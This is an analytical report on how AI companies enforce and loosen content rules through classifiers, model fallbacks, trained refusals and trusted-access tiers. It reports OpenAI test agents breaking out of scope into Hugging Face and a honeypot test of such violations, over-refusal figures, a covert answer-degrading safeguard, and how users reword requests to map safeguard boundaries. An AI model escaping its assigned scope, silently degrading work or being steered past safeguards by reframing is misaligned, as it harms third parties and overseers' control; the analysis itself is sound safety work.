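0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 0.35% = 0.062%

The measured rate was 0.01%, with a margin of 0.01 points, so misfires were probably rarer than that. This assumes the prompts that fell back were no easier for Opus 4.8 than the rest. In a separate test, where Fable 5 ran a simulated vending-machine business, the classifiers triggered no fallbacks.

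Adding strict rules for biology and hacking seems to have left the system's behavior on other subjects nearly unchanged. But the comparison uses tests from before the launch and measures only the effect of switching the classifiers on, not the effect of retraining them, which Anthropic did in June and August.

### Rules that stayed in the weights

The main model keeps its own rules when a classifier is lifted. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in Claude Code, its programming tool, on 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive requests that Anthropic's policy permits, running each one ten times. Without classifiers, the model refused 90.25% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.64% of the permitted ones. A partner with the cyber safeguards lifted can therefore still be refused, though rarely for legitimate security work.

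Opus 4.8 refused more of the malicious requests (95.24%) but helped with fewer of the permitted ones (94.84%). The newer model therefore helps more often with both kinds of request. That is the right starting point for a developer who wants the option to loosen a rule later. Anthropic doesn't say it aimed for this result.

Self-harm has no new classifier of its own, so the rule for it is in the weights, and the new model did worse than its predecessor. In conversations where a simulated user discussed suicide or self-harm over many turns, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time and Fable 5 58%, compared with 70% for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April. The margins of error are wide, but Anthropic's reviewers also found specific faults. The model more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, a practice that clinicians dispute.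 It also introduced diagnoses that the user had not mentioned and sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope.

Before launch, Anthropic edited the Claude.ai system prompt instead of retraining the model, and with the new prompt Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of the conversations. Like a policy sent to gpt-oss-safeguard, a system prompt is text that a developer can change or revert immediately. The new prompt reduced the substitutes and the diagnoses but had less effect on the model's tendency to validate self-harm as a way to cope, which Anthropic may address in training for a future model. The prompt also applies only to Claude.ai, so companies that build on the API have to write their own instructions or accept the weaker behavior.

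A system prompt may also affect several subjects at once, because the model receives the whole prompt in every conversation. With the Claude.ai prompt, Fable 5's refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49% across the 16 policy areas, which is still very low. The prompt contains many instructions, including a new one not to give doses or drug combinations to people who use illegal drugs, and the published figures don't show which instruction caused which refusals.

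A blocking classifier would have been a poor fix for the self-harm problem. It can only block an answer or let it through, while the model's faults were in how it talked to a distressed person over a long conversation. Refusing to continue could itself do harm. Falling back to Opus 4.8 would not have helped much either, since it scored 61% on the same test. Classifiers suit rules about what information to withhold, but when a rule concerns how to respond, the developer still has to work on the main model or its instructions.

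### When the model changes too

Anthropic's later releases also have looser rules, but they are weaker evidence about classifiers because the main model changed at the same time.

Claude Opus 5, released in July, falls back on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic chose not to train it on cybersecurity tasks. Users can scan source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5, but requests to write exploits still go to Opus 4.8. Biology questions do not fall back, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology. The rule applied to the student's vaccine question therefore depended on which model the student had chosen. Anthropic loosened the rules partly because Opus 5 is less capable, so the change is weak evidence of how precisely a classifier can separate harmless requests from harmful ones.

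Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, together with Mythos 5.1, and the two again share the same weights. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) instead reports roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. These are different measures, since an intervention can be correct. Axios also reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. That figure probably reflects the August improvement, because Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

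Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes at least three cybersecurity changes from Fable 5: a more capable model, updated classifiers and a looser policy that allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block the most advanced searches of this kind. Because the new model is better at hacking, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin, which on its own would have increased false positives. The updated classifiers and looser policy must have more than offset this increase, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

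Even the unchanged biology safeguards may have needed work, because Anthropic would have had to refit any probes in them to the new weights.

Anthropic has kept and extended access by subject. Biologists can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program for models with more permissive biology safeguards, and the September system card announced a similar route for security professionals. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers a later version, listed both programs as open to applications. Anthropic has also lifted restrictions by task. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan, without the need for direct access to the model. Because the product does nothing else, the purpose of its requests is limited in advance, while a classifier would have to infer that purpose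 from a request for vulnerabilities alone.

The new weights also changed the model's behavior on subjects where Anthropic had not meant to loosen it. In Anthropic's tests of harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Its results on the standard safety tests were mixed compared with Mythos 5's. The Claude.ai system prompt again improved its handling of harmful requests.

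## False alarms, model switches and hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's launch rules for Fable 5 were broad, and within hours some users who asked harmless questions got answers from a weaker model. For the first two days, another safeguard lowered the quality of certain answers without notice.

### What the 5% figure measures

Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions, on average, involve a fallback. That figure includes correct triggers as well as mistaken ones, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower. A session with one flagged request also counts the same as a session with fifty.

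An average over all users is a poor guide to any particular group. The launch rules sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so people who work in those fields must have had far more fallbacks than others. The numbers below are invented, but they fit both statements.

| Subject of the session | Sessions | Share with a fallback | Sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology or chemistry | 200 | 90% | 180 |
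| Computer security | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4.6% | 455 |

A biologist in this example loses Fable 5 in nine sessions out of ten, and a novelist in one out of a hundred.

More recent figures suggest that security work accounts for most of the blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's early results for Fable 5.2, released in November. Total blocks fell by about 55% compared with Fable 5.1, cybersecurity blocks by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two categories make up nearly all blocks, and c is the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that concerned cybersecurity, then

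0.60 × c + 0.40 × (1 − c) = 0.55, so c = 0.75

The inputs are rounded, so the true share could differ substantially from three quarters, but it is probably more than half. Anthropic also says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were false positives or part of the safety margin.

### Reported false alarms

In the best-known case, a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and was switched to Opus 4.8. The same question got a normal answer a day later. The rule covered most of biology, so the classifier may have correctly applied a rule that was too broad the first time. Anthropic did not announce its retrained biology classifier until August, so it may have adjusted a threshold in June, or something else in the conversation may have affected the score. One attempt on each day is not enough to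 determine why the result changed.

IBM's *Anthropic launches most powerful AI model yet, with new safety guardrails* quotes Gabe Goodhart, who leads architecture for the company's open AI work, as saying that the safeguards affected a brief early test in which he asked for a rigorous security audit. Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* mentions complaints that the safeguards hindered even innocuous security tasks. It also describes a test by the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, in which every turn of authorized, multi-step exploitation work went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's policy blocks exploit writing even when the target's owner has agreed to it, so these switches followed the policy, though for a professional with a signed contract the result is the same as a false alarm.

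Incident responders, who investigate computer break-ins, probably face a similar problem. Anthropic's policy treats log analysis and malware reverse engineering as benign. But a responder has to paste the intruder's commands and code into the conversation. The classifiers check all of the model's input, and a request to explain an attack can look much like a request to carry one out.

Other anecdotes are weaker. Noqta reports that a researcher's one-word message "Hello" and an immunologist's use of the word "cancer" set off silent fallbacks. Silent fallbacks match none of the safeguards Anthropic had described, because fallbacks came with a notice and the hidden safeguard did not use fallback.

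These cases show that the classifiers could misfire on simple questions, but not how often they did. Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### When the answering model changes partway

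A chat app sends the earlier conversation with each new message, and the model that receives it writes the next reply, so one model can take over from another mid-conversation.

Suppose the student with the vaccine question first asks for an essay plan, and Fable 5 writes one. The student then asks why some vaccine makers grow live virus. At launch, the biology classifier would probably have flagged this question, and Opus 4.8 would have answered it using Fable 5's plan. Next, the student asks for the full essay. If this request passes the classifiers and the app sends it to Fable 5, the essay will build on Opus 4.8's explanation, including any mistakes in it. If the explanation triggers the classifier again, Opus 4.8 will write the essay too. Either way, the quality and style of the answers can change for reasons unrelated to the student's phrasing. The app shows which model answered, but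 not how the other model's answer would have differed.

Switching models matters most in long tasks. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. In one of its tests, on the card game Slay the Spire, access to saved notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. If Opus 4.8 takes over halfway through a long project, it may make poorer use of the notes Fable 5 left. A switch is also more likely in long sessions, where users benefit most from Fable 5, because the classifiers have more chances to trigger.

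Switching models also requires extra computation. Providers store the processed form of a long prompt so that the model doesn't have to process it again for every reply. A second model can't use what the first one stored, so it has to process the whole prompt itself. Anthropic refunds developers the cost of this through a "fallback credit", but the extra processing still takes time.

### Apps and the API

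The system card describes different behavior for people who use Anthropic's apps and for developers who use its API.

| Where the request comes from | What happens after a flag | How the user or developer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answers | A notice names the model |
| API, default setting | The request stops without a fallback | The response gives a refusal and its category |
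| API, with fallback switched on | A designated model answers | The response records the fallback |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the customer can't change this | The interface logs an event |

Automatic fallback suits the student, who wants an answer and can read a notice. A program has to detect a refusal before it can handle it. The API returns refusals as normal responses, so software that checks only for error codes will treat a refusal as an answer.

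Suppose a company uses Fable 5 to summarize 10,000 research abstracts and count the main themes. If its program skips refusals, most of the missing summaries will be in biology and chemistry, and the count will understate both fields. If the company turns on fallback, it gets all the summaries, but Opus 4.8 writes most of those in biology. An apparent difference between biology and physics could then be due to the change of model. A careful developer would record which model wrote each summary. If consistency matters more than quality, the developer could run the whole batch on Opus 4.8.

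### What this does to benchmark scores

The same setting affects tests of the model's ability. Let f be the share of questions that the classifiers flag, and suppose that flagged questions are as hard as the rest. Then

score with fallback = (1 − f) × Fable 5's score + f × Opus 4.8's score

score with refusals marked wrong = (1 − f) × Fable 5's score

If Fable 5 would score 90% without classifiers, Opus 4.8 scores 80%, and the classifiers flag a fifth of the questions, the two formulas give 88% and 72%. On a biology test where the classifiers flag nine questions in ten, the formulas give 81% and 9%. Both results are valid, but a reader has to know which setting the tester used.

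For the cybersecurity chart in its launch post, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests, and Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. According to the system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because flagged requests fall back to that model. The second result is closer to what someone using the app would get.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out a similar gap. The public may not get the benchmark scores in Anthropic's announcement, because the filters send some prompts to Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic left out Fable 5's result on ProgramBench, a programming test, because rebuilding a compiled program triggers the cyber classifiers.

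Outside testers can count visible flags and correct for them, but they can't do this when a safeguard gives no sign that it acted.

### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic disclosed such a safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the software that prepares and runs their initial training, linking many machines for training, or designing specialized chips. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar protections, but was unsure how severe this concern was.

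For biology and cybersecurity, a flag led to a visible change of model. For frontier development, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not know. The original system card, which Lambert quotes, names three possible methods:

- changing the prompt before the model processes it;
- steering the model's activations, as in the refusal experiments described earlier;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which usually trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

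The card does not specify which method applied to which requests. All three methods could change the model's behavior for a flagged request without retraining the whole model, so this category rule could also be separate from the main model's ordinary weights.

In the original card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic forecast that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Goldman and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* also give 0.03%. Noqta gives 0.05% without citing a source, so 0.03% is the better-supported figure, although outsiders had no way to check it.

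This average also hides concentration. If the affected organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have touched 30% of their requests:

0.03% / 0.1% = 0.30

If they were large customers that sent 3% of all traffic, it would have touched 1%.

### Objections and reversal

Critics objected both to the secrecy and to the rule itself. Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. He found the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them, and asked why AI research didn't have a visible one too. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Others worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

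Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that under the rule Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would also affect people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The published description of the limits was narrower, so such research should have triggered the hidden safeguard only by mistake, though it could easily have triggered the biology classifier.

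Anthropic backed down late on June 10, the day after launch, and corrected the system card on June 11. Flagged requests about frontier development would now go to Opus 4.8 with the switch visible to users, and API users would receive a reason for the refusal. The company apologized for "the wrong tradeoff". It could change the rule this quickly because it had not trained the rule into the main model and already had a fallback system for other categories.

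The new arrangement resolved the objection to secrecy but not Howard's objection. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Why a visible limit has to be broader

Willison's post also includes Anthropic's explanation of its first choice. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

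Suppose a rival developer wants help with a system for training a large model. If the safeguard is visible, the developer can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, learning a little more about where the boundary is with each attempt. Anthropic can add a safety margin to make this search less useful, as it does for cybersecurity. If the safeguard is invisible, the developer gets an answer every time and can't easily tell which wording worked, so Anthropic needs less margin.

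The argument is sound but incomplete, because secrecy would probably have done more to slow a capable rival than to stop it. A rival could test training software by running the code, measuring its speed and comparing it with code from another model. The system card had also announced that the safeguard existed, so rivals knew to check.

Anthropic's reasoning also covers the number of false positives but not the harm each one does. A researcher who sees a notice can rephrase the question, use another model or apply for access, while one who unknowingly gets weakened code may spend days looking for a fault in the experiment. Visible false alarms could therefore do less total damage than hidden ones even if they were much more common.

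Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might mean more false positives for users while the company refined the classifiers. In its revised system card, Anthropic says the new safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research, but it no longer estimates the share of traffic affected.

Some developers remained suspicious of Claude after the hidden safeguard ended. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that in late November several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work, and that screenshots of the original system card were circulating again. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied on X that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work, but confirmed that the hidden safeguard had run during the first two days after the June launch.

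The accusers' published evidence doesn't link that safeguard to disrupted research. The most detailed logs, from a dating company's work in October and November, describe Claude discarding members' stated preferences. That work has nothing to do with frontier model development. Arbus attributed such behavior to Claude sticking too closely to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. One critic asked for independent tests because Anthropic had "done this in the past". The company once weakened answers in secret, so some users now find its denials harder to accept.

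### Fallback, refusal or a narrower rule

Anthropic defends fallback by saying that an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". The launch post includes no measurement of this, but it is surely true for the student, since Opus 4.8 can explain vaccine production well. For a benchmark or an automated pipeline, a clear refusal is often more useful because it doesn't mix the work of two models. The API's default meets that need if the developer's software recognizes refusals.

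Anthropic also defends its blocks, saying it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were overly broad. Holding the model back until the narrower biology classifier was ready would have made every user wait about two months, including those who never ask about biology. The wait might have been longer, because Anthropic uses retained traffic to find and reduce false positives, and it had no public traffic for Fable 5 before the launch. Users who met a block could still use Opus 4.8, the model they had before.

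A narrower rule might also have been easier to evade. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, predicted that the safeguards would fail against "even the laziest adversary". The safeguards held over many turns in O'Reilly's test, on tasks that were plainly about exploitation. That result supports strict blocking of such work, but it doesn't show that Anthropic also had to block harmless questions about proteins.

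The case for early release is stronger for biology and cybersecurity than for frontier development. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could do dangerous work in the first two subjects. For frontier development, the company said it was uncertain how severe the risk was, and the rule also protects its commercial position. Users who accept a temporary overreach in biology may reasonably ask for more evidence before accepting a permanent limit on building competing models.

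## OpenAI's cyber models and tests run with classifiers switched off

OpenAI was sending flagged requests to a weaker model months before Anthropic did so with Fable 5. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. It also ran classifiers to look for suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI therefore enforced its cybersecurity rule partly through the model's training and partly through separate classifiers, and it has since had to loosen both.

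At first the checks applied to whole accounts. A developer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex and regain it only by joining a program for verified users, though OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the program in February. The wording of a request often doesn't reveal whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, so members verify their identity, and OpenAI then relaxes some of the checks for them.

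### Two refusals of the same request

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of how far this relaxation goes. In the first, a user asks for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration if the user is verified. For an ordinary user, either the system flags the chat or GPT-5.5 itself declines and offers ways to detect the flaw.

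The user then asks to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the verified user, and suggests defensive checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant OpenAI trained to be more permissive, writes a program for attacking the live site and reports that the program worked against a local test service.

OpenAI describes trusted access as lowering "classifier-based refusals". That explains why the system no longer flags the first request, but not why the model no longer declines it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model happened to answer differently on another attempt or was told that the user is verified. If it was told, trusted access changes more than just the classifier.

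OpenAI makes the same distinction in its troubleshooting advice for the program. Approved customers may still see system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, and model-level refusals, in which the model responds but declines to help. Approval can reduce the system-level messages without removing the model's refusals.

### Why OpenAI trained separate models

In August 2026, OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offered general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual cyber guardrails around them. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further to refuse less and do better at some specialized tasks.

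OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests in an internal test of advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model | With the usual guardrails | With trusted access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 2.0% (Blue) |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | not reported | 95.0% (Red) |

Removing the guardrails let Sol complete 5 more requests per thousand, and retraining the model let it complete another 930 per thousand. This is the clearest published evidence that a developer can't loosen a rule by changing only the safeguards outside the model when the model has also been trained to follow that rule.

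The guardrails may still have been doing something. If the requests that Sol completed with them were a subset of those it completed without them, the guardrails stopped

1 − 1.5 / 2.0 = 25%

of the requests that the model was willing to answer. But it was willing to answer so few that this made almost no difference, and with numbers this small the 25% is very uncertain.

OpenAI built the test to measure the effect of GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it consists of requests that the ordinary model was likely to refuse. Lifting the guardrails should help more on everyday defensive work, where Sol refuses less. It is also unclear whether Blue access lifts the guardrails completely. OpenAI said in its August announcement that it removes them, but according to the company's current overview of the program, most existing safeguards still apply. If some were active during the test, the model's weights account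 for slightly less of the refusal. OpenAI attributes the remaining refusals to the model, and in its published example Sol writes the refusal in its own words.

Part of the gain from retraining could reflect greater skill, since OpenAI trained the variant for that too. Skill is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because Sol does well on difficult hacking benchmarks. The earlier variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also supports this view. It completed 57.3% of the same requests, although OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

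That figure also shows how hard it is to hit a target by training. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically to refuse less, and OpenAI needed a further variant to address the problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

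### The price of a variant

OpenAI released four cyber models in 2026: GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) confirms that GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses legitimate security work less often, and that the company fine-tuned it to add abilities such as analyzing compiled programs without their source code. Because each permissive variant is made from a specific main model, OpenAI has to make a new variant of each new main model to give verified users that model's improvements.

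The extra training made GPT-5.6-Cyber worse than Sol at some cybersecurity tasks. It scored lower on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. It also did worse on ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 turns. A customer who needs fewer refusals may therefore get a model that is less capable at some security tasks.

For the developer with the biology task, a more important question is whether the training affected other subjects. The cyber variants are the nearest commercial equivalent of doing that task in the weights, since OpenAI took a large model and loosened its rule for one category. Comparing Sol's and GPT-5.6-Cyber's refusals on biology, self-harm and hate speech would measure coupling directly. OpenAI's announcements of its first three variants include no such figures. OpenAI reported that spring that it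 had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, but for tests of its cyber abilities and safeguards.

Separate models also multiply quickly when several subjects have their own access rules. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, considers training a model for each level of authorization. He has in mind models that lack the restricted knowledge altogether, which makes them hard to attack, but he rejects the idea as impractical because a provider might have to maintain dozens of them. If each of k subjects can be either open or restricted for a given customer, the number of combinations is

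2ᵏ

If each subject can be either restricted or loosened, three subjects give 8 combinations and six give 64. OpenAI has avoided this growth so far by loosening only one subject. A laboratory with permission for advanced work in both security and virology would need another variant.

Wybitul prefers a single model whose answers pass through a check of both the subject and the user's credentials. By default, the system refuses requests that could be either harmless or harmful, and users unlock a subject by proving who they are. He estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. His main illustration starts with a model that begins to answer because its developer has trained it to be helpful. Sol does not meet that condition for advanced security work, so OpenAI could not rely on credentials and classifiers alone.

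### Access to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The Indian Express article *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that the public version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

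In late November 2026, the tiers worked as follows.

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | standard safeguards | fewer refusals | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals, with separate approval |

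Individuals can apply only for Blue, which requires a physical security key. Red is for approved organizations. Customers on either tier can't pass their access on to their own users, so a company can't build a public product on it.

Approved customers get looser rules only when they switch Daybreak on, which they do request by request for newer models. An approved organization can therefore use Astra under the standard rule for one task and a looser one for the next. OpenAI can also move a model between tiers without retraining it, and says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers. A Blue customer who upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol today comes under a stricter rule.

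It is less clear how Red access reduces Astra's refusals, because OpenAI has also built a way to adjust the rule into the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model so that its refusal boundary can be made more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. As with the refusal markers described earlier, the developer trains in the adjustment once and can use it later without further training. The card does not say whether OpenAI also uses the adjustment to loosen the rule for trusted customers.

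The existence of GPT-6 Cyber suggests that Astra under looser safeguards still didn't meet every need. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Blue access refused them all. Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so either the classifiers or the model could have caused those refusals, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference is in the weights. A run with Red access would have been more informative.

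### What remains when the classifiers are off

A permissive model solves the problem of refusals trained into the weights, but it makes the second limit of an external rule more serious, because little is left to enforce the rule wherever the model runs without its classifiers and access checks. OpenAI acknowledged in April that models trained to be more permissive need more restrictive deployment. It warned that customers might face limits on using GPT-5.4-Cyber where OpenAI keeps no data, or through other companies' platforms, because it may see less of who is using the model there and why. For GPT-6 Cyber, customers with a zero-retention arrangement have to set up separate safety processing.

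Companies also sometimes run their own models without the classifiers. Developers switch them off to measure what a model can do, and contractors and researchers may use versions without them, as happened with Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers. OpenAI therefore runs its main safety tests on Astra without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behavior is acceptable. Its jailbreak tests also attack the model directly.

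One of these tests lets an attacker adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in a whole series of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra does better on this test than the company's earlier models. But a high refusal rate from the model itself may not be enough against someone who can keep trying with no classifier in the way and no one watching the account. If attempts are independent, a hypothetical model that withstands 99% of them would pass a series of 100 only about 37% of the time.

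A model's refusals can also depend heavily on how a task is presented. With Blue access, Sol completed only 2.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests, yet it was the better of the two models at ExploitBench, the test on Chrome described earlier. The Indian Express reports that Sol scored 78.5% there and Astra 100%, in tests without production safeguards. OpenAI does not explain the contrast. Perhaps a benchmark presents exploitation as an exercise on a contained target, while a bare request for the same kind of code looks more like misuse. If so, the rule in Sol's weights depends partly on how Sol judges the setting, and a user could try to influence that judgment by describing a different setting. A low completion rate on direct requests doesn't show that the model would be safe without its classifiers.

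### Leaving the assigned scope

The best-known incident in OpenAI's tests involved a different kind of failure. In July 2026, agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) running in the company's test environments broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while pursuing an assigned task. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research in scope* (Riley, 2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber as partly a response to this incident.

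A content rule governs what a model may help with, such as writing an exploit, while a scope limit governs where it may act. Suppose a security firm asks a model to attack one of the firm's own servers, and the model also attacks a neighboring server that belongs to someone else. The commands could be identical, so a classifier that only checks for exploit work would either allow both attacks or block both, including the one the firm wanted. To allow only that one, the classifier would also need the list of targets the firm had authorized.

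A strict cyber classifier might therefore have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, but only by blocking this type of work altogether. OpenAI's classifiers for cyber requests are part of its production system and may well have been absent from the test environments. Their absence would be only one factor, because the agents also had to go beyond their task's boundaries, find a route out of the test environment, and continue without anyone stopping them. OpenAI later addressed these three factors by requiring alignment tests before a model is used internally, tightening isolation, and adding monitoring that alerts staff who can halt the work.

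OpenAI built ExploitGym Honeypot to measure scope violations. The test gives a model a difficult hacking assignment in an environment that also contains off-limits services that are easy to break into. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked an off-limits service in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. OpenAI observed no such attacks by GPT-6 Cyber when it added safety instructions to the prompt.

These results are good evidence that the two failures are separate. GPT-6 Cyber is permissive and better at exploitation than its predecessor, scoring 48.5% against 32.1% on the main ExploitGym test, yet it stays within its assignment far more reliably. OpenAI achieved this through training, which suits rules about conduct better than rules about subject matter. The evidence is limited because OpenAI ran the scope test itself and drew on an incident it already knew about. An agent might go out of scope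 in a way the test doesn't include.

OpenAI also uses external checks for scope, separate from its content classifiers. It monitors all of Astra's external tool use for signs of misaligned behavior. For GPT-6 Cyber, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) lists monitoring for actions outside the user's authorization and a separate check that blocks high-risk cyber assistance.

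### Keeping the gravest rules in both places

If switching off a classifier also removes the rule it enforces, a developer has a reason to train the most important rules into the model's weights as well. OpenAI has done both from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes a plan to train the model not to comply with harmful requests and to use detection tools that block or reroute unsafe activity. OpenAI made the plan after its models' scores in hacking contests rose from 27% to 76% in about three months.

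Two layers of protection can catch more dangerous requests than one. If the model's trained refusals and the classifier each miss 5% of these requests, and their misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both. The more often the same disguise works on both, the higher the real figure will be. A classifier can catch a request after a jailbreak has overcome the model's refusals, and the model can recognize content that a smaller, faster classifier doesn't understand. Wybitul mentions that attackers can exploit this gap in ability.

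OpenAI applies the same idea to users under 18. Astra's training included stricter limits for them on subjects such as eating disorders, self-harm and sexual content, and separate safeguards outside the model restrict some of the same material. The duplication seems reasonable for a rule that protects children and that the company doesn't expect to relax.

To loosen a rule that is in both the weights and the classifier, a developer has to retrain the model, retrain or adjust the classifier, and test each part alone as well as the two together. Changing only the classifier brings little benefit, as Sol's increase from 1.5% to 2.0% showed, and changing only the weights would also achieve little because the classifier would still block the answers. Tightening a rule is easier because a stricter classifier takes effect for every user behind it as soon as it is ready, and the developer can wait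 for the next main model to add the rule to the weights.

Overlap therefore works best for rules unlikely to need loosening. Rules against helping users deploy malware or steal credentials fit that description, and OpenAI said in May that its safeguards would still block both, even for verified users of GPT-5.5. Rules against helping with penetration testing do not, because the same work can be a legitimate job or a crime, depending on the user. Even GPT-6 Cyber limits requests that could cause severe harm to critical infrastructure and essential services, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

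For biology, the developer could train the main model to refuse to help turn a pathogen into a weapon and have a classifier block such help too, but leave the rules on virology teaching and vaccine research to the classifier alone. Whether the student's question about live virus gets an answer would then depend on a rule that the developer can change in one place.

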